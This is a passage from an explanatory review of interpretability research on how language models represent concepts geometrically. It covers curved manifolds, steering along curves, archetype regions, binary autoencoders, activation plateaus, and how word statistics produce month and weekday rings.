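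The model gives more weight to recent numbers than an ideal statistician would if told that all the numbers came from one fixed normal distribution. By the paper's formulas, that statistician would estimate, 300 numbers after the switch, a mean of about 392 and a spread of about 196. When the list switched back and forth several times, the model also adapted faster after later switches.

**Straight-line interventions.** The researchers then tried to move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Adding half of the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300, as in standard steering, raised the mean to 500 but also made the predicted distribution much wider, even though σ was supposed to stay the same. When they instead followed a smooth curve through the centroids for the intermediate means, σ stayed much closer to 100.

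The widening is clear, and Sarfati and colleagues attribute it to the straight path leaving the curve. But a straight path needn't widen the distribution. Averaging the log-probabilities of two normal distributions with the same spread gives another normal distribution with that spread. So if the model's outputs were exactly normal, and the step from its last activation to those outputs exactly linear, σ would have been 100 at the halfway point. The widening must come from departures from these conditions, perhaps in the tails of the distributions or in the normalising step before the output. The model's own path after a switch also runs through wide distributions. So although the straight path clearly leaves the curve for σ = 100, it may still pass through states that the model uses.

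The activations also aren't an additive mixture of separate terms for mean and spread. We can't accurately predict the centroids for other pairs of values by starting at the centroid for (500, 100) and adding the shifts along the mean curve and the spread curve. The two quantities seem to share a single curved sheet, so one named quantity need not correspond to one manifold.

An independent researcher has publicly reproduced most of the study, including the curves, the slow recovery of the spread and the difference between straight and curved interventions. The additive prediction failed again, with the largest errors at the corners of the sheet. The one discrepancy was in how well a probe for an intermediate mean can be interpolated from its neighbours. The researcher got much lower values than the paper reports, even with the original code.

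Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, by some of the same researchers, looks for similar movement in ordinary text. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations after each sentence of short stories, fitted a surface to them, and found that the activations move across it as the mood of a story changes. The arrangement of six basic emotions resembles a standard psychological map of how pleasant and energetic each emotion is. The published plot uses UMAP, a method that preserves local neighbourhoods but can distort larger distances, so it is weak evidence of the surface's true shape.

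### Why a curve saves space

Gurnee and colleagues offer a reason why networks would use curves. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text to break the line in the right place, which requires distinguishing about 150 values.

A network could give each count its own perpendicular direction, but this would use 150 dimensions for one quantity. It would also make every pair of counts equally far apart, so a small error could turn 42 into 97 as easily as into 43. When the network's estimate of the count is slightly uncertain, it would do better if 42 and 43 had similar representations.

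At the other extreme, the model could place all the counts along one ray from the origin. Neighbouring counts must be at least some distance δ apart to stay distinguishable despite noise, so the 150th must be at least 150δ from the origin. Counts on a ray differ only in length, and transformers repeatedly rescale activations to a standard length, which makes very large differences in length hard to use.

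A curve avoids both problems. It can keep every count at about the same length while spacing neighbours further apart, and it gains more room each time it bends into another dimension. To put numbers on this, suppose that no point may be further than 1 from the origin. We can place 150 values evenly on a line from −1 to 1, or around a circle of radius 1. We can also use four dimensions and let the value go once around a circle in the first two while it goes five times around a circle in the other two:

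(cos t, sin t, cos 5t, sin 5t) / √2

Every point on this curve has length 1, and the slow circle keeps the five laps of the fast one from coinciding.

| Arrangement of 150 values | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Slow and fast circles together | 4 | 0.151 |
| One perpendicular direction each | 150 | 1.414 |

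The four-dimensional curve separates neighbours 11 times as well as the line. A ray from the origin would need a length of about 23 to match it.

Because of the extra bends, the cosine similarity between two values on the four-dimensional curve falls from 0.99 for neighbours to −0.10 for values 15 apart, then rises again to 0.65 for values 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and found it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average activations for the 150 counts lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of their variance. An ordinary linear regression still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good straight-line fit doesn't rule out a curve.

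They also reproduced the pattern in a simulation without a network. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side, and made all other pairs repel. The points settled into a rippled loop. In three dimensions, the loop resembled the seam of a baseball, a shape other researchers had already seen for colours, dates and years.

The argument explains why many ordered values in a few dimensions should form a curve, but it doesn't show that the values are continuous, since it works equally well for 150 separate ones. It is also compatible with a description in terms of straight features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features, each active over a different range of counts, that together reproduce the curve closely. In that description, the ringing is interference between features that share too few dimensions. The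 argument doesn't explain the weekday circle very well either, because a model with thousands of dimensions could easily use seven for the days of the week. The statistics of text are the main explanation for that circle.

Hierarchies raise a similar problem of space, and some researchers propose solving it with hyperbolic geometry, in which space is negatively curved. A tree whose nodes each have three children has 59,049 nodes at depth ten. Volume in a flat space of fixed dimension grows only as a power of the distance from the centre, but in hyperbolic space it grows exponentially, as the tree does. Alvarado (2026), in *What Survives Composition?*, cites an experiment on WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of nouns, in which five-dimensional hyperbolic embeddings scored 0.825 at predicting missing links and flat ones that also used distance scored 0.024. Researchers imposed the geometry in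 that experiment, and the evidence that ordinary language models develop it by themselves is weaker. *HELM* (2025) reports varying degrees of negative curvature around the great majority of token embeddings. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured how tree-like the distances between activations are in ten open models. They found the final layers more tree-like than the middle ones, with little effect of model size. However, their scores for the middle layers are close to 1, and the formula they give can't exceed 0.5, so even the comparisons between layers need checking. Models may not need hyperbolic space anyway, because a flat space with thousands of dimensions has room for a large tree. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), successive principal components of ordinary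 flat representations separate WordNet's categories from the broadest to the narrowest.

### Concepts as regions between landmarks

Sarfati and colleagues suggest that a different kind of sum might succeed where their additive prediction failed. They point to the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, which Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. Under this hypothesis, a network has a large set of landmark points, called archetypes, divided into groups called tiles. Each active tile contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and the activation is the sum of these averages.

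A patch of an image that shows a rabbit-like animal near the middle might be

x = (0.8 rabbit + 0.2 cat) + (0.5 left + 0.5 right)

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points it is a line segment, and for three points that aren't in line it is a filled triangle. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one set and a point from the other. On this view, a concept is a landmark or the region around it, as in the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, where anything between two members of a category also belongs to it.

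The hypothesis resembles the additive mixture of manifolds, but it differs on what the points between known ones mean. The centre of the weekday circle is outside the manifold, so it needn't mean anything on the manifold account, but it is inside the convex hull of the seven days, where it is an equal mixture of all of them. The hypothesis also limits strength, because no weight can exceed 1, whereas an SAE sets no upper limit.

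Fel and colleagues argue that attention naturally produces this geometry. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from different positions, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. The sum of several heads' outputs therefore lies in the Minkowski sum of their convex hulls. The proof is correct, but the vectors that a head averages change with every input, so the proof doesn't establish that there are fixed archetypes shared across inputs, which the hypothesis requires. The proof also leaves out the other parts of a transformer, which add their own outputs to the residual stream.

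Their evidence comes from DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels. In its activations, the patches of a single image form a connected, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers remove the information about where each patch is. They then made three tests:

- They compared a straight line between two patches with a path that hops between similar patches. The straight line soon left the region where real activations lie, and the hopping path stayed close to it. This is weak evidence, because a path made of short hops between real activations could hardly do otherwise.
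- They rebuilt the patches of each image as weighted averages of a few archetypes, using a single tile. Ten archetypes per image were enough to beat an SAE. This is more surprising, since a weighted average is a much tighter constraint than a free sum. But the method chooses new archetypes for every image, while an SAE has to use one dictionary for all of them.
- They checked which archetypes tend to be active together, and found distinct blocks, as we would expect if archetypes belong to tiles.

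Fel and colleagues call these results preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same patterns. DINOv2 may also be an unusually favourable case, because its training compares images with two sets of about 128,000 learned prototypes, which could itself encourage landmarks.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations at one layer don't determine the tiles. For example, a regular hexagon is both the Minkowski sum of three line segments and the Minkowski sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions. Someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether the network combined three concepts with two landmarks each or two concepts with three landmarks each. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at the attention weights and at earlier layers, where the pieces may be visible before the network adds them.

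## The case for binary and discrete states

If concepts are landmarks, a network might use only the landmarks and give no meaning to the mixtures between them. Researchers who argue that representations are discrete usually have one of three claims in mind:

- Each coordinate of an activation takes only two values across all inputs.
- Each feature is either on or off, and its strength carries little information.
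- Activations fall into regions, and later layers treat all the points in a region almost alike.

These claims are largely independent. Suppose two on/off features have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The first coordinate is then 0, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.4, depending on which features are on, so on/off features don't imply two-valued coordinates. With dozens of such features, the values of one coordinate would form something like a smooth bell curve. A network can also have regions even if its activations vary smoothly, as long as small differences have little effect on later layers.

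Researchers can train a network to use a discrete code or apply one to describe a continuous network. Neither shows that networks become discrete without being trained to.

### Coordinates with only two values

The clearest examples of two-valued coordinates are image classifiers that Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, trained with an unusual penalty. The classifiers sort small photographs into 10 or 100 classes. The researchers inserted an extra linear layer just before the final classification step. If z is the activation at this layer and W holds the final weights, training minimises

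cross-entropy(Wz) + γ‖z‖²

Cross-entropy is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. It pushes z away from the origin, because a longer z makes the network more confident, but the push weakens as that probability approaches 1. The penalty pulls z back with a force that grows with its length. In the simplest case, with two classes and a single coordinate z equal to the log-odds of the right class, the two forces balance at z = 2.8 when γ is 0.01 and at z = 0.22 when γ is 1.

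For any fixed W, this loss has exactly one minimum for each class, so a flexible enough network minimizes it by sending every image of a class to the same point. Without the penalty, the loss has no minimum, because lengthening a correctly classified z always lowers it further. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli raised γ gradually from 0.01 to one million, and each class collapsed almost to a point. In the ten-class network, the distance from an image's activation to the nearest other class's centre averaged about 300 times the distance to its own. The ratio was about 3 in a network with the same extra layer but no penalty.

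The collapsed points sit near the corners of a hypercube centred on the origin, so each coordinate is close to one of two opposite values. To test this, the researchers fitted a mixture of two bell curves to each coordinate's values over all the training images. If the coordinate is two-valued, the curves should be narrow and far apart. Their centres were on average 19.8 standard deviations apart in the ten-class network and 31.8 in the 100-class one, compared with 2.2 and 1.3 without the penalty. Two equally common bell curves of equal width show separate peaks only when their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart, so the unpenalised coordinates had little or no gap between their two supposed values.

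The penalty explains why each class collapses to a point, but not why the points are corners, and Sbailò and Ghiringhelli offer only a tentative explanation. Rotating every z and adjusting W to match wouldn't change the loss, so the loss can't explain why the corners line up with the axes. The alignment plausibly comes from the optimiser, AdamW, which scales the updates to each parameter separately, but the paper doesn't compare AdamW with other optimisers.

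Ordinary classifiers undergo a milder change called neural collapse. Late in training, the representations of images in the same class gather around their mean, and the class means spread out at equal angles. This clustering doesn't require two-valued coordinates. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli ran the mixture test on only one type of unpenalised network, which failed it. That network could still have two-valued variables along directions other than the axes, which a test of single coordinates would miss.

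The result gives even less reason to expect two-valued coordinates in language models. Their training doesn't normally include this penalty, they predict one of tens of thousands of tokens instead of one of ten classes, and their residual stream has no special axes. The experiment is a better argument for building networks with binary codes. With the penalty, the smallest change to an image that altered the network's answer was about 45 times as large, and accuracy rose slightly.

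### Features that are on or off

An on/off feature can point in any direction. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) was an early attempt to build language models from such features. They started with a trained transformer and added a learned list of vectors, called codes, to its attention heads and, in some versions, its MLPs (the blocks of neurons that follow attention in each layer). They replaced each component's output with the sum of the k codes most similar to it, all at full strength. They then trained the whole model further so it could adapt.

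In one test, a small model had to continue strings of digits produced by a machine with 100 states. Single codes identified the machine's state with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When the researchers swapped the MLP codes for those of another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state. The codes reduced accuracy more on ordinary text. With eight codes per attention head, a model with 410 million parameters predicted 46.7% of tokens in Wikipedia articles correctly instead of 50.5%. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters matched the lower figure.

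These models use discrete features because Tamkin and colleagues trained them to. In preliminary experiments, performance was much worse when they kept the original weights fixed and trained only the codes. This suggests that the original activations weren't already close to a short sum of fixed codes.

Quirke and colleagues made the sparse autoencoder (SAE) binary but left the language model unchanged. They worried that many SAE features make sense only at high activation strengths. For example, one feature in a small model responds to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but to many kinds of text below that. If the exact strengths are unimportant, discarding them should give cleaner features while losing little.

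Their binary SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets them all to 1. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for training, so they substituted the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. They built binary transcoders the same way. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding its own input. Putting the binary versions into the language model damaged its predictions more than putting in graded versions did, so the discarded strengths had carried useful information.

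To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use that explanation to judge whether highlighted words activate the feature. On SmolLM2-135M, binary transcoders matched or beat graded ones at every layer and every k. When the researchers weighted each feature by how often it is active, the graded transcoders did slightly better overall.

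The weighting matters because a few very common features can account for most of the activity. Suppose 99 features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one feature is active on 50% of tokens and scores 0.4. The plain average is 0.895, but the weighted average is 0.48. In one layer of SmolLM2-135M, the most common binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no graded feature was active on more than 10%. The very common binary features tended to be hard to interpret.

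Frequent, uninterpretable features could arise if on/off atoms encode a graded feature in binary. Suppose the graded feature's strength is a whole number from 0 to 7. Three atoms that point the same way, with lengths 4, 2 and 1, can represent it exactly. The shortest atom is on whenever the strength is odd, which is half the time if all eight strengths are equally common, but "odd strength" is not a meaningful concept. Quirke and colleagues similarly suspect that information once stored in weak activations moves into frequent, uninterpretable features.

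The one exception was a single run on the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2, where binary transcoders scored higher even after weighting, at 0.80 against 0.66 on the highlighted-word test. Quirke and colleagues still advise against binary transcoders for most purposes. They suggest mixing binary and graded features, since some concepts are best expressed as discrete values and others as continuous ones.

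Ordinary SAEs also have some very common features, so binarising isn't their only cause. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of these features represent something the model uses. They removed the directions of the common features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. Almost no common features appeared, so these features reflect the activations and not just the training method. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions, which lets an SAE represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

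Some of these features track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing the pair changes that uncertainty. These quantities are always relevant and vary by degree, so they are the hardest cases for the view that features are only on or off.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tried to avoid very common features by changing the training objective. Their encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix and applies a step function, which turns negative numbers into 0 and all others into 1. The decoder adds up the vectors for the bits that are 1. In addition to reconstruction error, the objective penalises two properties of each batch of 512 activations:

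- The first penalty adds up −q log₂ q over all bits, where q is the share of the batch for which a bit is 1. This is small when a bit is almost always 0 or almost always 1. (A full entropy would include a matching term for 0.)
- The second penalises covariance between bits, which discourages them from switching on and off together.

The method recovered the correct entropy on artificial vectors built from independent random bits, so it works when the underlying variables are binary. Models of language with binary underlying variables could give a reason to expect such variables in text, but Cho and colleagues' tests on language models don't establish that text has them.

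Cho and colleagues tested five layers of two small Llama models. The binary autoencoder found more active features than any of the graded alternatives at four of the five. At layer 11 of Llama 3.2 1B it found 5,464, against 3,417 for the next best. Its features were often less interpretable, however, with an average score of 0.36 at that layer against 0.53 for the best alternative. Cho and colleagues think its scores are lower because it captures more complex features. They also note that it may split a continuous attribute, such as a colour value, into several bits, in which case a higher count doesn't mean it has found more concepts.

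They report no significant difference in reconstruction error, but their figures don't always support this. At layer 14 their error was 0.04, close to the 0.03 of one competing method but over a thousand times the 0.00003 of another. A variant of their method gives more direct evidence that strength matters. They grouped the bits in fours, which gave each direction 16 possible strengths instead of two, and kept the number of directions the same. This reduced the error at layer 11 by 40%.

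Unlike Quirke and colleagues, they found no very common features. The two studies used different models and different objectives, and only one of the objectives penalises bits that vary a lot. Whether a binary description contains very common features may therefore depend as much on the researcher's choices as on the language model.

The same problem affects any discrete code fitted to a fixed network. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) assigned each activation of V-JEPA 2, a video model, to the nearest of eight learned vectors. Liu argues that any symbolic structure must come from the video model, because its weights never change. But this procedure would divide even a smooth cloud of points into cells. The video model can explain why a symbol is more common for one kind of action than another, but the division into symbols comes from the procedure.

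Liu's results are evidence against discrete states. The symbols' frequencies differed significantly between contrasting kinds of action, but they carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about which kind a video showed. A code that perfectly distinguished two equally common categories would carry 1 bit. Liu concludes that V-JEPA 2 represents the differences as gradual shifts without sharp boundaries.

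### Regions that a network treats alike

Even if activations vary smoothly, a network can use them in a discrete way. In one sense, every network built from ReLUs does this. Consider a tiny network that computes

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

When x is below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only one neuron is on and the output is 2x. Above 1, both are on and the output is 2. Each on/off pattern corresponds to an interval with its own linear formula. With more inputs, the intervals become flat-sided regions called polytopes.

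In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed polytopes, or groups of nearby ones, as the basic units of interpretation. They recorded only which neurons were on in a small GPT-2 model, grouped tokens with similar patterns, and found groups with a shared meaning, such as words for patients in medical trials. In an image classifier, polytope boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it was larger in layers closer to the output.

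Other results were less favourable. Black and colleagues expected that scaling up an activation would change the predicted class where boundaries were dense, but the class often changed where boundaries were sparse. They also found that many directions kept a single meaning across many polytopes, as the flat view predicts.

Polytopes are also poor candidates for discrete states. In the tiny network, all points between 0 and 1 belong to the same polytope, but their outputs range from 0 to 2. The discrete view requires activation plateaus, which are regions where the output hardly changes, like the flat parts below 0 and above 1.

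Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in their *Interim research report*, looked for plateaus in the smallest GPT-2 model. They took an activation from an early layer, moved it step by step in a random direction, and measured how much the output changed. The output barely changed at first when they started from a real activation, but it began to change immediately when they started from a random point. Some robustness is to be expected, because almost any small random change is nearly perpendicular to the directions that later layers read, but real activations were more robust than random points.

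Plateaus seem to depend on which features occur together. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial activations from SAE atoms. The model's sensitivity to changes in them closely resembled its sensitivity around real activations, but only when the artificial activations matched real ones in the number of atoms and the angles between them.

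Janiak and colleagues, in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another. They chose two prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same phrase ending in "in". If A and B are the activations at that word after the first layer, and F runs the rest of the network, they measured

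d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

as α went from 0 to 1. If the network responded evenly, d would rise in a straight line. For dissimilar prompts like these it stayed low, jumped near the middle, and then levelled off. For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the rise was close to a straight line. The researchers take this to mean that the similar prompts share a region. If so, differences within a region still have some effect on the output.

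Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models. Untrained networks responded almost evenly, and the jumps became sharper with training and in larger models, so the plateaus are learned. A path between two prompts typically crossed one plateau boundary while hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off, so plateaus are also much larger than polytopes. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B with a somewhat different method.

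Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, investigated which parts of a network create these plateaus. They moved between pairs of prompts in GPT-2 Large and recorded the result after every layer. The plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with each layer. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant along the path, but not when they held the attention head outputs constant.

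They also measured sensitivity directly, by calculating how much tiny changes in each MLP's input would change its output. Sensitivity peaked at the plateau boundary. The density of polytope boundaries also rose there, which links plateaus to polytopes. The density didn't rise for pairs of prompts that had no plateaus.

Several layers can together produce a sharp separation between two states even if each layer changes values only gently. Suppose each layer turns a value x between 0 and 1 into 3x² − 2x³, an S-shaped curve that moves values towards the nearer end. The values 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.35 and 0.65 after one layer, but 0.03 and 0.97 after five. The final output looks like one of two states, although the value still varied smoothly in the early layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim likewise found sharper plateaus when more layers separated the change from the measurement. Whether an activation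 counts as discrete can therefore depend on how many layers come after it.

These experiments are the best evidence that ordinary language models have discrete states, because nobody trained the networks to have plateaus or fitted a discrete code to them. But the tests that move an activation between prompts mostly show that networks distinguish one word from another. The prompts differ in their last token, and the researchers change its activation in an early layer, where it still largely reflects which token it is. Tokens are already discrete, and no real input is halfway between "very" and "in". A plateau around each word doesn't show that the network also treats temperature or time as a set of separate states. The finding that weekdays form seven spokes comes closer to testing this, because it concerns the values of a single concept.

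Plateaus may also result from error correction. A network that computes with many features in superposition needs to remove the interference between them, so it should respond more readily to a change along one feature's direction than to a change that mixes several.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in six language models. They made directions for concepts such as wealth and gender by subtracting average activations, and measured how far they had to push an activation along each direction before it left its plateau. They then pushed along mixtures of two directions and fitted the results to

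(a/a₁)ᵖ + (b/b₁)ᵖ = 1

Here a and b are the amounts of the push along the two directions, and a₁ and b₁ are the amounts needed along each direction alone. If p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters, once a is measured in units of a₁ and b in units of b₁. If p is larger, a push that mixes the two directions needs to be bigger. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for concept directions, 2.19 for common SAE atoms, and close to 2 for random directions and principal components.

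The pattern was consistent but the effect was small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. If each feature had a fully separate threshold, the push would have to be 41% larger. The researchers expect the true effect to be stronger, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from those features.

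Error correction would support only part of the claim that features are on or off. It could suppress a feature below some threshold, but the feature's strength could still matter above it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that plateaus could have a different cause. Activations may lie on a curved manifold, and later layers may move stray points back onto it. Those layers would then cancel small movements off the manifold, but position along it could still vary smoothly.

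## How word statistics can produce circles and curves

The vectors for the months form a ring in large language models and in word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector and has no later layers to process it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) argues that these rings have a common source in the text. If the frequency with which two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, vectors that store those frequencies will form a ring.

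### From word counts to coordinates

word2vec learns from which words appear near each other. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j in the same short stretch of text. Training approximately arranges the vectors so that the dot product of the vectors for i and j equals

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry of M is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they appear together three times as often as that. It is never more than 2.

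The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can reproduce only the main patterns in M. These are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying it by M only rescales it, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each of the top eigenvectors gives every word one coordinate, which is the word's entry in the list multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue.

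Karkada and colleagues assume that moving two months along by the same amount leaves their entry in M unchanged, and they call this translation symmetry. In Wikipedia, the entries fall off roughly exponentially as the interval between the months grows. The symmetry is only approximate, but Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, found that the interval alone explains 87% of the variation between pairs of months in a 17-million-word sample.

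### Seven days on a circle

Suppose the entry of M for two days of the week is 1 if they are the same day, 0.5 if they are one day apart, 0.2 if they are two apart and 0.1 if they are three apart. Monday's row is then 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, and every other row is the same list shifted along, wrapping around at the end.

Now take a wave that completes k whole cycles in a week, so that day j has the value cos(jθ), with θ = k × 360°/7. Multiplying the wave by M adds up the values of all seven days, weighted by their similarity to day j. The days m before and m after j have equal weights, and

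cos((j + m)θ) + cos((j − m)θ) = 2 cos(mθ) cos(jθ)

The total for day j is therefore

(1 + cos θ + 0.4 cos 2θ + 0.2 cos 3θ) × cos(jθ)

The bracket is the same for every day, so the wave is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The same argument works for sines, so the eigenvalues come in pairs.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Eigenvectors | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
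| 0 | 2.60 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1.35 | 2 | 61.6% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 2 | 24.6% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2 | 13.8% |

The wave with no cycles gives every day the same value, so subtracting the mean removes it. The leading pair is then a cosine and a sine, each with one cycle per week. Plotting one against the other puts the days in order around a circle of radius 0.62. The pair accounts for about 62% of the variance.

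The next pair of waves goes round twice as fast, on a circle of radius 0.39. Adding one of these waves as a third dimension makes the ring rise and fall twice, forming a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found this saddle for the months. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, had already noticed that the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B bend through a third dimension, which the usual flat plot doesn't show.

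The ring depends on similarity falling as days get further apart in the week. If all pairs of different days were equally similar, the six remaining eigenvalues would be equal, and the days would sit at equal distances from each other in no particular order. The derivation works even if the variable has only seven values, with nothing between Monday and Tuesday.

### Why years bend and ripple

Years don't wrap around, so their curve has two ends, but it can't be straight. Suppose that each year's vector has length 1 and that similarity halves with every year of separation. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their dot product, so the distances between years one, two, three and four apart are 1.00, 1.22, 1.32 and 1.37. On a straight line, years two apart would be twice as distant as consecutive years. Here they are only 1.22 times as distant, so the path has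 to turn at every step, and a long run of years has to keep turning into new dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues derive the exact shape for exponential decay. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the range. The leading one runs from low values in the early years to high values in the late ones. The next is high in the middle and low at both ends, so plotting the two together gives an arch. (PCA can also produce arches as artefacts.) Further components add faster waves, whose amplitude is

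√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where k is the frequency and σ measures how slowly similarity decays. Fast waves are small, so they look like ripples on the arch.

A linear probe can read a date from a curved representation because a weighted sum of the same sine waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues analyse the case where the values form a closed loop. There, one frequency explains 61% of the variance in position, three explain 83%, and ten explain 94%.

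They also propose that the theory explains the rippled curve that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts. The theory fits this case less well because the number of characters so far in a line isn't a word in the text, so counts of word pairs can't directly determine how a model represents it.

### The match with real models

To test the predictions, Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia. They estimated σ from the word counts and compared the predicted curves with the embeddings and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. In both the embeddings and the activations, the months formed a ring and the years an arch. Plots of pairs of higher components for the years also had the predicted looping shapes, with kinks at the two world wars. The kinks appear because Wikipedia's many articles about those years break the symmetry.

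The theory also roughly explains map-like representations. For the 48 contiguous US states, it predicts that the leading components vary slowly across the country, and they do in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma.

Some of the fit depends on choices in the analysis. The researchers left "May" out when they chose the axes for the word embeddings, because it is also a verb. For the states in Gemma, they dropped the leading component, which mostly tracked whether a state's name takes two tokens. The simple version of the theory also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half are negative in Wikipedia. The predictions usually get the relative sizes of the waves right but not the overall scale.

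"May" also shows a limit of explaining a language model by word-pair statistics. When the researchers gave Gemma the month names alone, "May" stayed out of place in every layer, but it moved towards its proper place from layer to layer when they put each name after "The month of the year is". The network therefore uses context to improve the ring, which a fixed word vector can't do.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) provides a partial theoretical link between word embeddings and language models. It analyses a simplified model in which training can choose any vector for each word and each context. As with word embeddings, training this model to predict the next word leads the vectors to factor a matrix of text statistics, and the patterns with the largest singular values emerge first. However, the matrix records only whether a word ever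 follows a context, not how often. The analysis also assumes at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, while Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for 256,000 tokens.

### Deleting the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring comes only from sentences that mention two months. They describe the test as removing those sentences, but they actually edited M. They set every entry for a pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance, and left the entries between months and other words unchanged. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a ring in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original values of the entries that had been set to 0.

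The information must have come from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse holds for "beach". In a smaller test, the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to 0, and the ring reappeared. It did not reappear when they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead. They had identified the seasonal words by comparing them with the months' embeddings, so these words were bound to work well. But words picked at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error as more were added, though more slowly.

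Their proof of this robustness starts from a latent variable t, the time of year. Word i has its own peak season tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is positive near the peak and negative far from it. Suppose that words occur independently of each other once the season is fixed. Averaging over the year then gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the interval between the two peaks. Translation symmetry is now a consequence of the model, and it covers every seasonal word, not just the months.

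Suppose there are 1,000 such words, with peaks spread evenly over the year. January's entry in the leading eigenvector is a weighted sum over all 1,000, and deleting the month pairs removes only 12 of the terms, so January moves by only about 1%. The leading eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block stays the same size. The Davis–Kahan theorem then implies that the leading eigenvectors barely rotate.

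In the idealised theory, the ring survives because the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, so they keep the large shared patterns and lose the local effect of the deletion. With as many dimensions as words, they could reproduce the zeros left by the deletion exactly, and the ring would disappear.

Analogies such as king − man + woman = queen are similarly robust and still hold when the word pairs involved are removed. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains this with a model in which each word has a set of binary attributes.

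The deletion test is good evidence that a widely shared variable shapes the word embeddings. It is weaker evidence about language models, because it didn't involve retraining one on edited text. The test also can't establish whether the variable is continuous, because twelve separate seasons would produce the same symmetry among the months, and even binary word data can produce rings.

### Chords, trees and the night sky

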